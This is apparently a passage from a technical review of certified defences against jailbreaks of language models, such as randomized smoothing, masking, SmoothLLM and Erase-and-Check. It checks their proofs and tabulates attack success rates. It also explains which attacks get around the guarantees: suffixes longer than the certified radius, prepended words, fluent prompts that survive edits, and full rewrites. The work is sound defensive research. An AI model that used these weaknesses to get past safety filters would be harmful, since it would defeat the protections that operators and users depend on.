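p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the more common and the less common decision. But the proof actually arrives at

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ

and this difference removes the certificate at the setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend. They keep 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The proof then requires a lead of 1.4, and the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

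The reported radii do not follow even from the weaker condition stated in the theorem. At 70% retention, Cheng and colleagues report an average radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG, but with their 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, that condition allows at most seven. Under the condition from the proof, a defender must keep fewer than half of the tokens to certify robustness to one changed token, and about 3% to certify robustness to 20. Even keeping 10% reduced MMLU accuracy to 34.2%, from 67.9% at 70% retention.

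The measured results do not depend on the theorem. GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, AutoDAN's from 72.1% to 1.5%, and TAP's from 68.9% to 0.8%. (TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to write the attack.) Part of the drop may come from fine-tuning on about 400 harmful instructions, since the paper doesn't test a model that received the same training without masks. The paper is also inconsistent about the damage to ordinary answers. It describes both its accuracy measures as MMLU, but for the same 70% setting one table gives 94.1% and another 67.9%.

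### Combining tokens and embeddings

A certificate that only counts changed tokens gives the same weight to replacing a word with a near-synonym as to replacing it with an unrelated word. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, on the ICML 2026 programme, tries to remove this limitation. It selects a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to embeddings, so that the certificate accounts for both the number of changed tokens and how far each one moves.

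The earlier example shows why the combination could help. If each of the 20 replaced tokens has a 10% chance of being selected, a typical copy contains two of them and its shift is 1.41 instead of 4.47. But that copy contains only a tenth of the prompt, so p may be much lower.

The method pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats an adversarial suffix as a replacement for this padding. Its certificate therefore assumes a suffix of fixed length and does not cover attacks that rewrite the request. It is the only jailbreak certificate described here that uses noisy text embeddings, so its results are particularly relevant to RESTA, but the abstract gives no certified radii or attack success rates.

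*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) certifies safety filters that read text and images together, against an attacker who makes discrete changes to the text's tokens and small continuous changes to the image.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Lin and colleagues describe disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, a defence separate from their embedding-noise detector, as "guaranteed". It garbles several copies of the prompt's text, repairs each one by paraphrasing, spelling correction or a similar rewrite, and has the model answer all of them. If more than half of the answers comply, the user receives an answer to the original prompt, and otherwise one of the refusals.

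Their theorem concerns the vote. If each of N copies leads to a refusal with probability α, the vote refuses with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. An exact binomial calculation shows that about 0.70 is enough, so the bound is looser than claimed. For the faster version with two copies, the bound requires α to be at least 1.37, which is impossible because α is a probability.

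The theorem does not certify any set of prompts, because α depends on the prompt and the attacker chooses the prompt. To connect α with the amount of garbling q, Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and does not guarantee that the function rises. A defender would therefore need to prove that garbling restores refusals at a guaranteed minimum rate, which Lin and colleagues assume.

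The measured results are good but fall well short of a guarantee. This table shows percentages without and with the defence, for the version in which a small trained network chooses the type of rewrite.

| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, GCG | 95.2 → 0 | 49.4 → 0 | 19.4 → 1.0 | not tested |
| ASR, PAIR | 98 → 20 | 12 → 2 | 32 → 10 | 56 → 12 |
| ASR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 80 → 38 | 31 → 1 | 60 → 38 | 64 → 31 |
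| IFEval | 38.1 → 36.7 | 36.6 → 33.6 | 61.6 → 58.0 | 63.2 → 61.2 |

The repair step preserves ordinary answers much better than SmoothLLM does, but ten copies take 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7 for one.

### Whether the certificates cover real jailbreaks

The valid numerical certificates for noise cover changes to about two tokens anywhere in a short request, or six to twelve in a padded region. A GCG suffix often has 20 tokens, PAIR can rewrite the whole prompt, and a role-play scenario may surround the request with hundreds of new words. The proofs for masking and replacement also compare prompts position by position, so inserting one word at the start moves every later token and can count as changing nearly all of them.

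SmoothLLM's guarantee has a different weakness, in that it assumes changing a certain number of characters breaks the attack. Pratap and colleagues point out that if a jailbreak still works after more edits than SmoothLLM makes, the formula's probability of stopping it falls towards zero. For example, if SmoothLLM alters 10% of a 1,000-character prompt, it guarantees nothing against an attack that still works after 100 changes. Their fluent prompts often still worked after such edits.

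A deterministic method gives a stronger guarantee for suffixes. Erase-and-Check deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and rejects the prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the request alone. The defence therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests on their own, whatever the suffix contains. According to Pratap and colleagues, its developers reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two filters.

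But that proof holds only if the attack is at the end of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues found that the fluent jailbreaks succeeded at exactly the same rate however many tokens the defence erased, because no deletion left a plain harmful request behind. The method also rejects many harmless prompts. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it cut Vicuna's IFEval score from 38.1% to 19.3%.

A defender who adds noise to embeddings can measure what share of stored jailbreak prompts a certificate covers. For each jailbreak, the defender pads the plain version of the request to the same length, estimates p for the padded version and measures the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The certificate covers the jailbreak if this distance is less than the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). If PAIR has rewritten the whole prompt, the distance depends mostly on how the defender aligns the tokens, and even the best alignment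 will probably leave the prompt far outside the radius.
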